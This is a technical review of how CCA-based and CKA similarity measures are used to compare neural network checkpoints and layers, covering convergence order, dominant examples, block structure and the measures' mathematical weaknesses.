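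Such directions do exist. Lampinen and colleagues review an experiment from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) in which a small network learned to classify an easy (linear) feature and a hard (highly nonlinear) feature of its input, and generalised perfectly on both. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%. PWCCA's weights grow with the size of the activity, while variance grows with its square, so this tenfold gap in variance would become roughly a threefold gap in weight. That is better than dropping the hard feature, but still underweights it, since the network needed both equally.

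The imbalance arises because features that a network learns first tend to end up with more variance. Training the hard feature first reduced the imbalance. In checkpoint studies, PWCCA may therefore give more weight to whatever a network learned early, and a layer could appear nearly settled while it is still acquiring harder features.

Researchers still use projection-weighted CCA. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) includes it among its similarity measures and describes it as counting two representations as similar when their dominant directions align. This description is more neutral than one based on signal and noise, and the evidence supports it better.

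### The order of layers in LSTM language models

An LSTM updates its activations after each word, so each row of its activation matrix corresponds to a position in the text. Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA to compare every layer with its state at the end of training. The layers closer to the input settled first, both in shallow LSTMs trained on the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 and in a deeper LSTM trained on WikiText-2. Google Research's blog post about the work, *How Can Neural Network Similarity Help Us Understand Training and Generalization?* (2018), describes layer 1 converging before layer 2, layer 2 before layer 3, and so on.

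For the deeper LSTM, using the plain mean instead changes the result noticeably. Morcos and colleagues take this as evidence that the weighting is important, and write that the weighted mean shows the effect more accurately. But this assumes that the layers really do converge from the bottom up. Without that assumption, the comparison shows only that the two averages differ, and the weighted one mainly describes the layer's larger directions.

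They also ran controls without CCA, using cosine and Euclidean distance. These compare activations neuron by neuron, which is valid within a single training run. Both showed a bottom-up pattern in the shallow and deep LSTMs, although with substantially more noise. Both distances count a rotation of the activations as a change, so their flaws differ from CCA's. The bottom-up order in these LSTMs is therefore probably not just a product of the projection weighting, though how clear it looks depends on the measure.

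Morcos and colleagues also used PWCCA to compare separately trained image networks. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and five with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. The early layers were about equally similar in both groups, but in later layers the networks with correct labels resembled each other more. The memorising networks were no more similar to each other than to networks trained on the correct labels. Wider networks also converged to more similar representations. The distance between trained networks fell from about 0.47 for the narrowest to 0.28 for the widest, while before training it fell only from about 0.67 to 0.63. Across the networks of different widths, distance correlated with test accuracy at −0.96, and Morcos and colleagues suggested that it might predict accuracy without a validation set. A reviewer objected that width could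 explain the correlation, since wider networks were both more similar and more accurate. Comparing networks of the same width would have been a better test.

### Parts of speech before topics

In her doctoral thesis, *Training Dynamics of Neural Language Models*, Saphra (2021) observes that the SVCCA and PWCCA papers both studied LSTMs only tangentially. Saphra and Lopez (2018) made a language model their main subject in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*. They wanted to know when the model learned particular kinds of linguistic information, which comparing it with its own final state can't show.

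Their model had an embedding layer, which gives each word the same vector in every context, followed by two recurrent LSTM layers. They trained it on over 227 million words of Wikipedia for 50 epochs and ran it on a test text after each one. For comparison, they trained separate LSTMs, called taggers, which read the same kind of text but predict a label for the next word instead of the word itself.

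| Labels | Number of classes | Accuracy on the next word's label | Accuracy after training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 17 | 50% | 21% |
| Part of speech, fine | 36 | 51% | 14% |
| Meaning, coarse | 14 | 55% | 22% |
| Meaning, fine | 67 | 50% | 17% |
| Topic | 100 | 36% | 5% |

The meaning labels make distinctions that part-of-speech labels don't, such as whether a comma joins items or separates alternatives. Each word's topic label is the Wikipedia article it comes from.

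Saphra and Lopez used SVCCA to compare each layer of the language model at every epoch with the corresponding layer of each finished tagger. They reasoned that if a language model encodes parts of speech, its representation should resemble that of a network trained to predict them. This approach needs only one tagger for each kind of label, whereas the usual method trains a new probe on every checkpoint. The SVCCA comparisons took hours, compared with days for the probes.

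They also measured reference points for high and low scores. Two language models that differed only in their random starting weights reached a similarity of about 0.64, so a tagger could hardly be expected to score higher. For the low reference point, they used the taggers trained on shuffled labels. These were still somewhat similar to the language model, probably because both networks process the same text and its structure shapes their representations whatever they predict.

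In the recurrent layers, the coarse part-of-speech tagger was the most similar to the language model, followed by the meaning taggers. The topic tagger was the least similar and the slowest to stabilise. Saphra and Lopez conclude that the model learns parts of speech early and continues to learn topic later. They suggest that predicting the next part of speech easily reduces the loss at first, while topic requires the model to retain content words over longer distances.

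The first recurrent layer initially became less similar to all the taggers and then more similar. Unlike the recurrent layers, which became more similar overall, the embedding layer began very similar to the taggers' embeddings and grew less similar throughout training. Saphra and Lopez's explanation is that any network learning a language task first learns the same simple word properties and later replaces them with ones suited to its own task.

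The topic result is the hardest to interpret. The language model was consistently less similar to the real topic tagger than to the one trained on shuffled topics. Saphra and Lopez think the model discards the context needed to identify topic early in training and recovers some of it later. But if similarity to a tagger measures how well the model encodes topic, we would not expect a tagger trained on meaningless labels to score higher. The real topic tagger was also right only 36% of the time, so similarity to it may not be a very good measure of topic encoding.

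The ranking of the labels also depends on the design. When Saphra and Lopez used taggers that label the current word instead of the next one, the coarse part-of-speech scores fell sharply and the fine ones became the highest. The shapes of the curves over training changed much less, so the claim about timing is somewhat safer than the ranking. In the thesis, Saphra adds that there is no theoretical reason for two such layers to be similar, even if they do the same job, although in practice they often are.

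Saphra and Lopez also trained probes on the language model's layers, and the probes' results hardly changed as the model trained. Since the model was improving, they concluded that probes were not sensitive enough to study learning. It is also possible that the labels were already easy to read from the first checkpoint, and SVCCA was detecting later changes in how the model represented them.

A later study, *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023), casts some doubt on how general the order is. It probed checkpoints of BERT, a transformer, from five random starting points. Probes for both part of speech and topic reached over 90% of their final scores within the first 10,000 of 2 million steps. The study used a different architecture, measure and topic dataset from the LSTM work, so it doesn't directly contradict that result. It did find that syntax in general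 came early.

In Saphra and Lopez's model, the second recurrent layer settled slightly before the first, which is a small counterexample to bottom-up convergence. They suggest that their much larger dataset may be responsible. By the first checkpoint the model had already been trained on 227 million words, so any bottom-up phase might have been over. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues had a similar problem with BERT, whose earliest public checkpoint after the start of training was at step 20,000. By then scores on many tasks were close to their final values, so they trained the model again from the same starting points and saved 29 earlier checkpoints. Widely spaced checkpoints can easily miss the period in which the layers differ.

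### Learning-rate warmup and restarts

In *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Heuristics*, Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018) used CCA to compare checkpoints and investigate why warmup works. Warmup is a common training technique that starts with a very small learning rate and raises it gradually. It is especially useful with large batches, where each step averages over many examples and researchers use a correspondingly high learning rate.

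They trained VGG-11, a convolutional network whose last few layers are fully connected, on CIFAR-10 in three ways. One run used batches of 100 images and a learning rate of 0.05. The other two used batches of 5,000 and a learning rate of 2.5, which one run used from the start and the other reached after 200 steps of warmup. They then compared each layer at step 200 with the same layer before training.

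The fully connected layers remained relatively similar to their starting state when training used small batches or large batches with warmup, but not when it used large batches without warmup. Gotmare and colleagues concluded that warmup prevents large, unstable changes in these layers.

The similarity scores alone couldn't establish this, because a layer's activations depend on every layer below it. The fully connected layers' activations might have differed only because their inputs from the convolutional layers did. To test this, Gotmare and colleagues trained with large batches and no warmup, but froze the fully connected layers for the first 200 steps. After those 200 steps, validation accuracy was comparable to the run with warmup. They found similar results in two residual networks.

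This is a stronger use of CCA than most, since a separate experiment tested the explanation suggested by the scores. A run that froze some of the convolutional layers instead would have strengthened the evidence further, because freezing any large part of a network might make early training more stable. Freeze training stops updating the lower layers first, whereas in this experiment it helped to freeze the upper layers, but only at the very beginning of training.

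Gotmare and colleagues also examined restarts, in which the learning rate falls almost to zero and then jumps back up. Restarts can help test whether layers stop changing only because the training steps have become tiny. They compared a VGG-16 network at epoch 150, just before a restart, with the same network at epoch 155, when the learning rate was again close to its maximum of 0.05. The representations changed little, especially in the lower layers. Small steps therefore can't be the whole reason the lower layers had stopped changing, at least as far as CCA can detect, although five epochs is a short test.

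## Why CKA replaced CCA for most comparisons (2019)

Raghu and colleagues chose CCA because it is invariant to any linear transformation that the next layer can undo. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues argued that this invariance is too broad and proposed linear CKA, which is invariant only to rotation and uniform scaling.

### Too few inputs for the number of neurons

Kornblith and colleagues proved that invariance to all invertible linear maps makes a similarity score useless once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are comparison inputs. If the activation matrices X and Y each have n linearly independent rows (inputs) and p ≥ n columns (neurons), then p − n rows can be added to each to form square, invertible matrices X′ and Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible and satisfies X′A = Y′, so XA = Y. A measure with this invariance therefore gives X and Y the same score against any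 third representation, even if X comes from a trained network and Y is random numbers.

CCA scores become misleading well before that point. In the earlier four-input example, each layer spans a plane in a three-dimensional space. Two planes through the origin of such a space always share a line, so one canonical correlation is always 1 and the mean is at least 0.5. The layers (a, b) and (a+b, c) scored 0.5, which could be read as half similar even though it is the lowest possible score.

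If two layers each have p linearly independent neurons, their centred activations on n inputs share at least 2p − (n − 1) directions. With 512 neurons per layer and 600 inputs, they share at least 425 directions, so mean CCA is at least 425/512 ≈ 0.83 regardless of what the layers encode.

Using more inputs solves this problem, but some convolutional layers have more neurons than the training set has examples. Kornblith and colleagues found it unnatural that comparing two networks could take more data than training them. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) found that measures that ignore more kinds of change need more inputs before their scores stabilise.

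### Gradient descent depends on scale

The other objection applies regardless of the number of inputs. The next layer could undo any stretching of the activations, but it has to learn to do so, and gradient descent learns faster along directions with more variance.

When gradient descent trains a linear model on a layer's activations, each step multiplies the error along a principal direction with variance λ by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.1, one step removes 90% of the error along a direction with variance 9, but only 10% along a direction with variance 1. After ten steps, almost no error remains along the first direction and 35% remains along the second, so if training stops early, the result depends on how the activations were scaled.

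Rotation has no such effect under plain gradient descent. If the random starting weights have no preferred direction, a fixed rotation of the activations doesn't change the distribution of training paths. This argument is less exact for Adam, which adjusts each weight's step size separately and so depends on the choice of axes.

A similarity measure that ignores both rotation and the scale of individual neurons must also ignore every other invertible linear map, because the singular value decomposition factors any invertible matrix into a rotation, a separate rescaling of each axis and another rotation.

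Kornblith and colleagues also gave evidence that scale carries information in trained networks. Networks trained from different random starting weights had similar large principal components, so the distances between images were similar too. These distances have practical uses such as style transfer, which redraws one image in the style of another. A fully invariant score can't distinguish a pair of networks that match only in their large components from a pair that match only in their small ones.

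### The case for ignoring every linear map

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, start from a different principle, that a measure should ignore exactly those changes that leave a model's output probabilities the same. Language models and many classifiers score each possible output y with a dot product, f(x)ᵀg(y), where f(x) is the last representation of the input and g(y) is a learned vector for the output. Replacing f with Af and g with A⁻ᵀg leaves all these scores unchanged for any invertible A. Conversely, if the vectors span the whole space and two models give identical probabilities, an invertible linear map relates their last representations. By this standard CCA has the right invariance, while CKA can be below 1 for two models that always give identical probabilities.

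The theorem covers only the last representation and requires the probabilities to be exactly equal. Nielsen and colleagues proved that near equality isn't enough when measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Two models can have an arbitrarily small divergence while no linear map comes close to relating their representations. A later paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), uses a stricter comparison based on logits, the raw scores before conversion to probabilities. It proves that if two models' logits are close enough on average, the mean CCA between their last representations must be high.

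The negative result matters for comparing checkpoints because the usual training loss is closely related to KL divergence. A network's last representation can keep changing after the loss levels off, even by a measure that ignores every linear map. So a falling canonical correlation late in training doesn't necessarily mean that the network's predictions are changing much.

I would not expect one invariance to suit every question.

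CCA is better suited to testing whether two checkpoints make the same information available to a linear layer, and CKA to testing whether they organise inputs in the same way, which also affects how the layers above learn. Kornblith and colleagues themselves call measuring similarity an "ill-defined" problem, because it isn't clear which aspects of a representation a score should capture.

### Comparing similarities between inputs

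CCA searches for matching directions in two layers. CKA avoids this search by first comparing the inputs with each other within each layer. For a centred activation matrix X, XXᵀ has one row and one column per input, and each entry is the dot product of two inputs' activations. The entry is positive when the layer responds to the two inputs in similar ways and negative when it responds in opposite ways.

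The table below gives these dot products for the four-input example, with neurons a and b at the early checkpoint and a+b and c at the later one. The remaining pairs repeat these values.

| Pair of inputs | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | −2 | −3 |
| 2 and 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | −1 |

Inputs 1 and 4 are still opposites at the later checkpoint. Inputs 2 and 3 were also opposites, but now produce identical activations.

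Linear CKA treats each full table as a long list of numbers and computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries. Each term in the denominator is the length of one list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the example, the numerator is 32 and the lengths are √32 and √80, so CKA is 0.63.

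The formula also shows that rotation and uniform scaling don't affect CKA. Rotating X gives XQ, and XQQᵀXᵀ is the same table as XXᵀ. Doubling all activations multiplies every entry of the table by four, which doesn't change the angle. But other linear maps change the score. CCA gives 1 for the layers (a, b) and (a+b, b), while CKA gives 0.80 because the similarities between inputs have changed.

The same score can be written in terms of neurons:

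CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here YᵀX contains n times the covariance of each neuron in Y with each neuron in X. This version takes less computation when there are more inputs than neurons, and it doesn't require a matrix decomposition. Statisticians already knew linear CKA as the RV coefficient, which dates from 1976. CKA can also replace the dot product with another measure of similarity between inputs, called a kernel. Kornblith and colleagues tried a kernel that can give more weight to small distances, but it gave similar results in most experiments, and the linear version became the usual choice.

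### CKA as CCA weighted by variance

To see how CKA relates to CCA, let uᵢ be the unit-length response pattern along the i-th principal direction of X, and vⱼ the same for Y. The squared dot product ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² measures how much two patterns overlap. For two layers with p neurons each, the mean squared canonical correlation is the sum of these overlaps divided by p:

mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / p

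If λᵢ and μⱼ are the variances along the two directions, then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² · √Σⱼμⱼ²)

The CCA and CKA formulas use the same overlaps between directions, but CKA multiplies each overlap by the variances of the two directions.

In the first case, the two checkpoints contain the same two directions, but the variances along them change from 9 and 1 to 1 and 9. Every canonical correlation is 1. CKA is (9 × 1 + 1 × 9) / 82, or about 0.22.

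In the other case, the checkpoints share one direction with variance 99, and each also has ten directions with variance 1 that have no counterpart in the other. One of the eleven canonical correlations is 1 and the rest are 0, so mean CCA is 0.09. CKA is 99² / (99² + 10), or 0.999.

| Measure | Same directions, variances swapped | One large shared direction, ten small unshared ones |
|---|---|---|
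| Mean CCA | 1 | 0.09 |
| SVCCA (99% of variance) | 1 | 0.10 |
| Linear regression | 1 | 0.91 |
| Normalised Bures similarity | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Linear CKA | 0.22 | 0.999 |

The unshared directions account for about 9% of each layer's variance, which linear regression leaves unexplained. CKA drops by only 0.001 because a direction shared by both layers counts in proportion to the square of its variance, so a high-variance shared direction dominates the score. A few inputs with very large activations can create such a direction.

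In checkpoint studies, a CKA convergence curve can therefore look finished before the network has learned a feature it needs. In the small network that Lampinen and colleagues describe, an easy feature had about ten times the variance of an equally necessary hard one, so CKA would weight the easy one about 100 times as heavily. If the layer contained only these two features, a checkpoint that had not yet learned the hard one could still have a CKA of 0.995 with the final checkpoint.

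Normalised Bures similarity, also in the table, measures how well two representations match after the best rotation of one onto the other. It ignores the same changes as CKA but depends less on the largest directions, so choosing an invariance doesn't determine how much each direction should count. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) reports that the two scores can differ by a factor of two or three, as they do in the swapped-variance case.

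Kornblith and colleagues also showed that CCA and CKA are two ends of a continuum. A regularised form of CCA multiplies each direction's contribution by λ/(λ + κ), where λ is the variance along that direction and κ is a constant the researcher chooses. Directions with variance far above κ count almost equally, and those far below it count very little. With suitable normalisation, setting κ to zero gives mean squared CCA, and increasing it without limit gives linear CKA. Kornblith and colleagues considered regularised CCA less useful for exploring networks because the score depends on κ, for which there is no obvious value.

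### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on a task with a known answer. They trained ten convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the same ten-layer design but different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was at the same depth. They excluded the output layer, which left nine candidates, so random guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

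| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| CKA without normalisation | 22.2% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

The difference is very large, and changing SVCCA's variance cutoff didn't help. The result for unnormalised CKA shows that weighting by variance isn't enough on its own, because without the denominator, a layer with large activations can score highly against almost anything.

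Mean CCA did much worse than guessing, which suggests a systematic bias toward the wrong layers. One possible cause is layer width. Williams and colleagues note that earlier work flattened convolutional layers, which makes the early ones very wide. The first layers here have 16 channels on a 32-by-32 grid, or 16,384 neurons, while the last hidden layer has 64. If two layers are unrelated, their mean squared canonical correlation is roughly the width of the wider one divided by the number of inputs. With 50,000 training images, that is 0.33 for the widest layers, so a narrower layer may score higher with one of them by chance than with its true counterpart.

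The results for transformers fit this explanation, since all the layers had the same width. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten transformer encoders to translate English into German and compared their 12 sublayers on 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words). They recorded activations at four places in each sublayer. Accuracy ranged from 36.9% to 98.1% depending on the measure and the place, well above the 8% expected by chance. PWCCA beat linear CKA at three of the four places, for example by 96.1% to 86.0% just after the attention or feed-forward operation.

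CKA detected one pattern that CCA missed. Attention and feed-forward sublayers differed consistently in the scale of their features across the ten networks, and CCA is unaffected by such rescaling.

Another experiment checked CKA against classifier accuracy. In a convolutional network made eight times deeper than the original, CKA showed that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. Kornblith and colleagues then trained a classifier on each layer's activations, and its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, confirming that the extra layers added little.

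The case for CKA over CCA was therefore strong for convolutional networks but much weaker for transformers. Later researchers adopted linear CKA for both anyway.

### What the test implies for the earlier findings

The layer-matching test compares networks from separate training runs, whereas a convergence curve compares checkpoints from a single run. A measure could fail to match layers across networks and still follow a single layer through training. Raghu and colleagues' layer maps are a rough version of the test within one run, and they show layers increasingly resembling their own final states, as measured by SVCCA.

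The failure is still a reason for caution, because the evidence for bottom-up convergence comes from comparing the curves of different layers. If wide layers get higher scores by chance, and the widest layers are near the input, those layers will appear to settle sooner, which is the same pattern the 2017 study reported.

Chance scores probably don't explain the whole finding. Raghu and colleagues' Fourier method limits the number of variables in each comparison to the number of channels. Morcos and colleagues also found the bottom-up order in LSTMs using cosine and Euclidean distance, which don't search for correlated directions. The order of the layers is therefore more trustworthy than the height of any particular SVCCA curve.

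Like CCA, CKA tends to give scores that are too high when there are few inputs. Its curves mostly follow the highest-variance directions. A CKA curve that agrees with an SVCCA curve is useful evidence because the two measures treat low-variance directions very differently.

### Adding up change over a run

Researchers can measure how much a layer changed over a whole run, including changes it later reversed, by adding up the differences between successive checkpoints. However, 1 − CKA isn't suitable for this because it isn't a true distance. It can violate the triangle inequality, the rule that going from one point to another through a third can't be shorter than going directly.

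CKA is the cosine of the angle between two tables of similarities. Suppose a layer's table turns by 30 degrees between the first and second checkpoints, and by another 30 degrees in the same direction before the third. Each step has a CKA of 0.866, so 1 − CKA is 0.134 per step and 0.268 in total. The first and third checkpoints are 60 degrees apart, so their CKA is 0.5 and 1 − CKA is also 0.5. Measured by 1 − CKA, the route through the middle checkpoint is only about half as long as the direct one.

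Saving more checkpoints makes this worse. If the same 60-degree turn takes ten equal steps, 1 − CKA summed over the steps is 0.055, and with 60 steps it is 0.009. A researcher who saved checkpoints often enough would conclude the layer had hardly changed.

Using the angle itself, arccos(CKA), which Williams and colleagues introduced as a distance, solves this. The two 30-degree steps then correctly add up to 60 degrees. Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2022) call this measure angular CKA and explain its geometry in *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations*. After centring and scaling, each table of similarities is a point on a high-dimensional sphere, and angular CKA is the length of the shortest arc between two such points.

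Violations of the triangle inequality also occur in real data. Williams and colleagues tested 1 minus a regularised mean correlation, a measure related to CCA, and found at least one violation for 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions and for 10,128 of 100,000 pairs of image networks. They expected violations to be more common when many representations are close together, as those of neighbouring checkpoints are.

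Converting CKA to an angle changes the shape of an ordinary convergence curve, but not which layer is closer to its final state at a given time. A CKA of 0.99 looks almost finished, but it corresponds to an angle of 8 degrees, slightly more than the change in angle when CKA rises from 0.90 to 0.95. A plot of CKA can therefore make late changes look smaller than a plot of angles would. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), a study of how small early differences affect training, uses angular CKA for the simpler reason that it increases as representations become less similar.

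Lange and colleagues used angular CKA to follow a small residual network on CIFAR-10, saving its weights every ten batches. The vast majority of the change occurred in the first epoch. They also measured each layer's progress along the shortest arc from the raw pixels to the correct labels. Progress was zero in every layer before training and began to rise after a few steps. Saving only one checkpoint per epoch would have missed most of these early changes.

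In *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, Krishnagopal (2026) divided the total length of a layer's path by the direct distance between its start and end. A ratio of 1 means the layer went straight to its final state. Small networks received ten random numbers and had to decide whether an odd or even number of the first k were positive. When training stopped at 75% accuracy, the average ratio was 1.01 for k = 1 and 4.18 for k = 4, so the harder task produced a much less direct path. Harder tasks also took longer to learn, but the difference remained when all networks trained for 300 steps, with ratios of 1.27 and 5.14.

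Krishnagopal used a distance related to Bures similarity, then repeated the analysis with √(1 − CKA), which also obeys the triangle inequality. In a robustness check across four levels of difficulty, the ratio rose at every level in all ten runs with the Bures distance and in nine of ten with the CKA distance.

Path length depends on how often checkpoints are saved, even when it is measured with a true distance. Widely spaced checkpoints miss detours between them, which shortens the measured path. On a related task with k = 4, the ratio fell from 2.05 with a checkpoint every epoch to 1.71 with one every 20 epochs. Closely spaced checkpoints also record small random fluctuations, which add length even if the layer ends up where it started. Path lengths are therefore comparable only between runs with the same checkpoint spacing.

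## How a few inputs can decide a CKA score (2020 to 2022)

CKA weights directions by their variance, so a single direction with very high variance can determine almost the whole score. Starting in 2020, researchers found such directions in many large image classifiers and traced them to a small group of images. A CKA comparison between checkpoints may therefore mostly reflect how the network responds to those few images.

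### Blocks of near-identical layers

In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) drew layer maps for residual networks of many sizes, including CIFAR-10 networks with 14 to 164 layers and up to ten times the usual number of channels. Maps of the smaller networks looked like a fine checkerboard, because activations recorded just after a shortcut connection resemble each other more than those recorded between shortcuts. In very deep or very wide networks, a large bright square covered much of the map, usually in the last two of the network's three stages, which meant that a long run of consecutive layers had almost the same representation according to CKA. Nguyen and colleagues called this pattern the block structure.

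The block pattern depends on how large the network is relative to its training data. Narrower networks developed blocks too when trained on only part of CIFAR-10. Blocks also appeared in networks without shortcut connections, so the shortcuts can't be the whole cause.

Within a block, the first principal component accounts for most of each layer's variance and stays nearly the same from one layer to the next. As its share of the variance approaches 1, the CKA between two layers approaches the squared cosine between their response patterns along that component. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the first component from every layer and recomputed the CKA map, the block almost vanished.

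It was less clear what this component encoded. Blocks appeared in every training run of a given large network, but CKA between the blocks of two runs was very low, even though layers outside the blocks matched reasonably well. So the component that looked important within each network differed from one training run to another.

### Images that dominate a layer

The same researchers, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, found an explanation two years later in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022). They measured how far each test image lies along a layer's first principal component. Most images had small values, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. These few images, called dominant examples, largely determine the component's direction.

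The dominant examples within a network look alike. They all had blue backgrounds in one ResNet-164 (a network with 164 layers) and white backgrounds in another that started from different random weights. In networks trained on scans of lymph-node tissue, they shared features such as a clear pink background or large dark spots. The same images dominated layers far apart in the same block, which explains why those layers resemble each other. The dominant images changed between training runs, so the runs don't match.

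To test this, Nguyen and colleagues removed the most dominant images from the comparison inputs and recomputed the layer maps without changing the networks. Removing the top 10% eliminated the block structure in all three ResNet-164 runs they examined. In one run, removing the top 1% was enough.

A made-up example shows how strongly such images can affect a comparison between checkpoints. Suppose a layer's activations on 10,000 images vary along 100 directions, each with variance 1. Along another direction, 100 of the images produce an activation of 100 and the rest produce 0. This direction has variance 99, about half of the layer's total variance.

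| Dominant inputs at the two checkpoints | Ordinary directions | CKA | CKA without dominant inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 100 | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| A different 100 | Identical | 0.01 | 1 |

Dominant examples can distort a convergence curve in either direction. In the first row, CKA makes the layer look converged even though it has changed almost completely for 99% of the inputs. In the second, CKA makes the layer look entirely different even though it is unchanged for 98% of them.

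### A stable map with changing contents

Nguyen and colleagues also tracked the block structure through training, which gave their most important result for checkpoint studies. They trained a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs, drew a layer map for each checkpoint, and compared the checkpoints with the finished network.

The separate maps showed part of their final pattern by the first epoch and hardly changed after epoch 20. But the representations in the block were still considerably different from their final state, especially during the first half of training, and the dominant images stabilised only much later. In a second ResNet-110 with different starting weights, the map took slightly longer to reach its final shape, and early checkpoints had very low similarity to the last one. Its dominant images also kept changing long after the map had stopped.

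These findings are compatible because a layer map for a single checkpoint compares the layers only with each other. If the dominant images throughout the block changed from ones with blue backgrounds to ones with white backgrounds, the layers would still be similar to each other and the map would look the same. A stable layer map therefore doesn't show that the representations are stable, which researchers can test only by comparing activations from different checkpoints directly.

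Even the direct comparison can be hard to interpret. In a ResNet-164, Nguyen and colleagues tracked one image that was dominant at the end of training. Its value along the first component was low before training and fell sharply at epochs 120 and 240, when its activations also shrank. At all three points, the network's representations were highly dissimilar to the final ones. A convergence curve for these layers would therefore drop steeply four-fifths of the way through training and then recover, even though the cosine schedule would have reduced the learning rate to about a tenth of its maximum by epoch 240.

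The second row of the table shows that CKA can fall sharply when only the dominant inputs change, so the change at epoch 240 may not mean that the network reorganised. Nguyen and colleagues don't report the comparison between checkpoints with the dominant images removed, so it is unclear how much of the late change affected other images.

In a ResNet-110, the large component began to explain most of the variance at around step 30, less than a tenth of the way through the first epoch. From then on, a CKA curve for the affected layers would mostly reflect which images were dominant.

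Changes in the dominant images could also make a network falsely appear to converge from the bottom up. Blocks form mostly in the later layers, so these changes would reduce the upper layers' scores and leave the lower layers' scores mostly unaffected. The upper layers would then seem to settle late, even if they had learned the rest of their representation just as quickly. This is a much greater risk for CKA studies of large networks trained on small datasets than for the early evidence of bottom-up convergence, which came from SVCCA. SVCCA weights all the directions it keeps equally, so a few dominant images have less influence on its scores.

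### Moving points without changing the classification

Examples that dominate a CKA score occur naturally. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) analyzed mathematically how linear CKA changes when some of the points in a representation move together.

Suppose X is a centred activation matrix, and we make a copy of it in which a fraction ρ of the inputs, called S, stay in place. We shift all the other inputs by the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, the CKA between X and the copy approaches

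CKA → ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) · √D

The numerator of the middle fraction is the squared length of the average activation vector in S, and the denominator is the average squared length over all inputs. D is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal directions. It estimates how many directions the layer effectively uses. D is 50 if 50 directions have equal variance and the rest have none, and close to 1 if one direction has almost all the variance.

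CKA compares tables of similarities between inputs. After a very large shift, the copy's table depends almost entirely on whether two inputs belong to the same group. The limit therefore depends on how well this two-way split matches the similarities in the original layer, and most splits match them poorly. The direction of the shift doesn't affect the limit.

The formula also covers a single outlier. After centring, moving one input away from the rest is equivalent to moving the rest away from it, so ρ is 1/n. With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 100 and an outlier that began at a typical distance from the mean, CKA approaches about 0.001 as the outlier moves farther away, even though the other 9,999 inputs haven't moved relative to each other.

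Davari and colleagues tested the effect on two artificial clusters of 10,000 points each, drawn from unit cubes in 1,000 dimensions. They moved one cluster as a whole, which left the distances within each cluster unchanged, but CKA quickly fell below 0.2. The formula gives a limit of about 0.11 for these clusters.

Such a shift may have no effect on a linear classifier. The classifier computes w·x, the dot product of its weights w and the activations x, and compares the result with a threshold. If the direction of the shift, v, is at right angles to w, then w·(x + cv) = w·x for any distance c, so every point stays on the same side of the boundary and at the same distance from it. In a network, the shift doesn't change the next layer's output if v is at right angles to all of that layer's weight vectors. Such a direction always exists when a layer has more neurons than the next one.

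To check this on real activations, Davari and colleagues took the last hidden layer of a nine-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. From these activations, a linear classifier sorted 10,000 training images with about 91% accuracy. They then moved the activations for one class of images in a direction that didn't cross the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and shifted activations fell to nearly 0, although one linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving the activations for a single image also reduced CKA drastically, but only at much larger distances.

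Plain CCA is far less sensitive to this shift. The shift alters activations along only one direction, so in a layer with 64 neurons, at least 63 of the canonical correlations remain 1.

### Choosing the CKA map in advance

Davari and colleagues also showed that they could choose a layer map and train a network to produce it. They took a trained network and trained it further with a two-part loss. One part kept its outputs close to those of the original network, and the other penalised differences between its layer map and the target map. They adjusted the balance between the two during training according to validation accuracy.

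| Network, trained on CIFAR-10 | Original accuracy | First and last layers made similar | All layers made similar | All layers made dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, nine layers | 85.9% | 85.4% | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| Vision transformer, eight blocks | 88.7% | 88.3% | 88.5% | 85.2% |

Most of the changes lowered accuracy by half a percentage point or less. The exception was making all the transformer's blocks dissimilar, which lowered it by 3.5 points. On corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, the convolutional networks' average accuracy was between 65.5% and 66.0%, compared with 66.0% for the original. Davari and colleagues also produced maps that resembled a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, from networks with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%.

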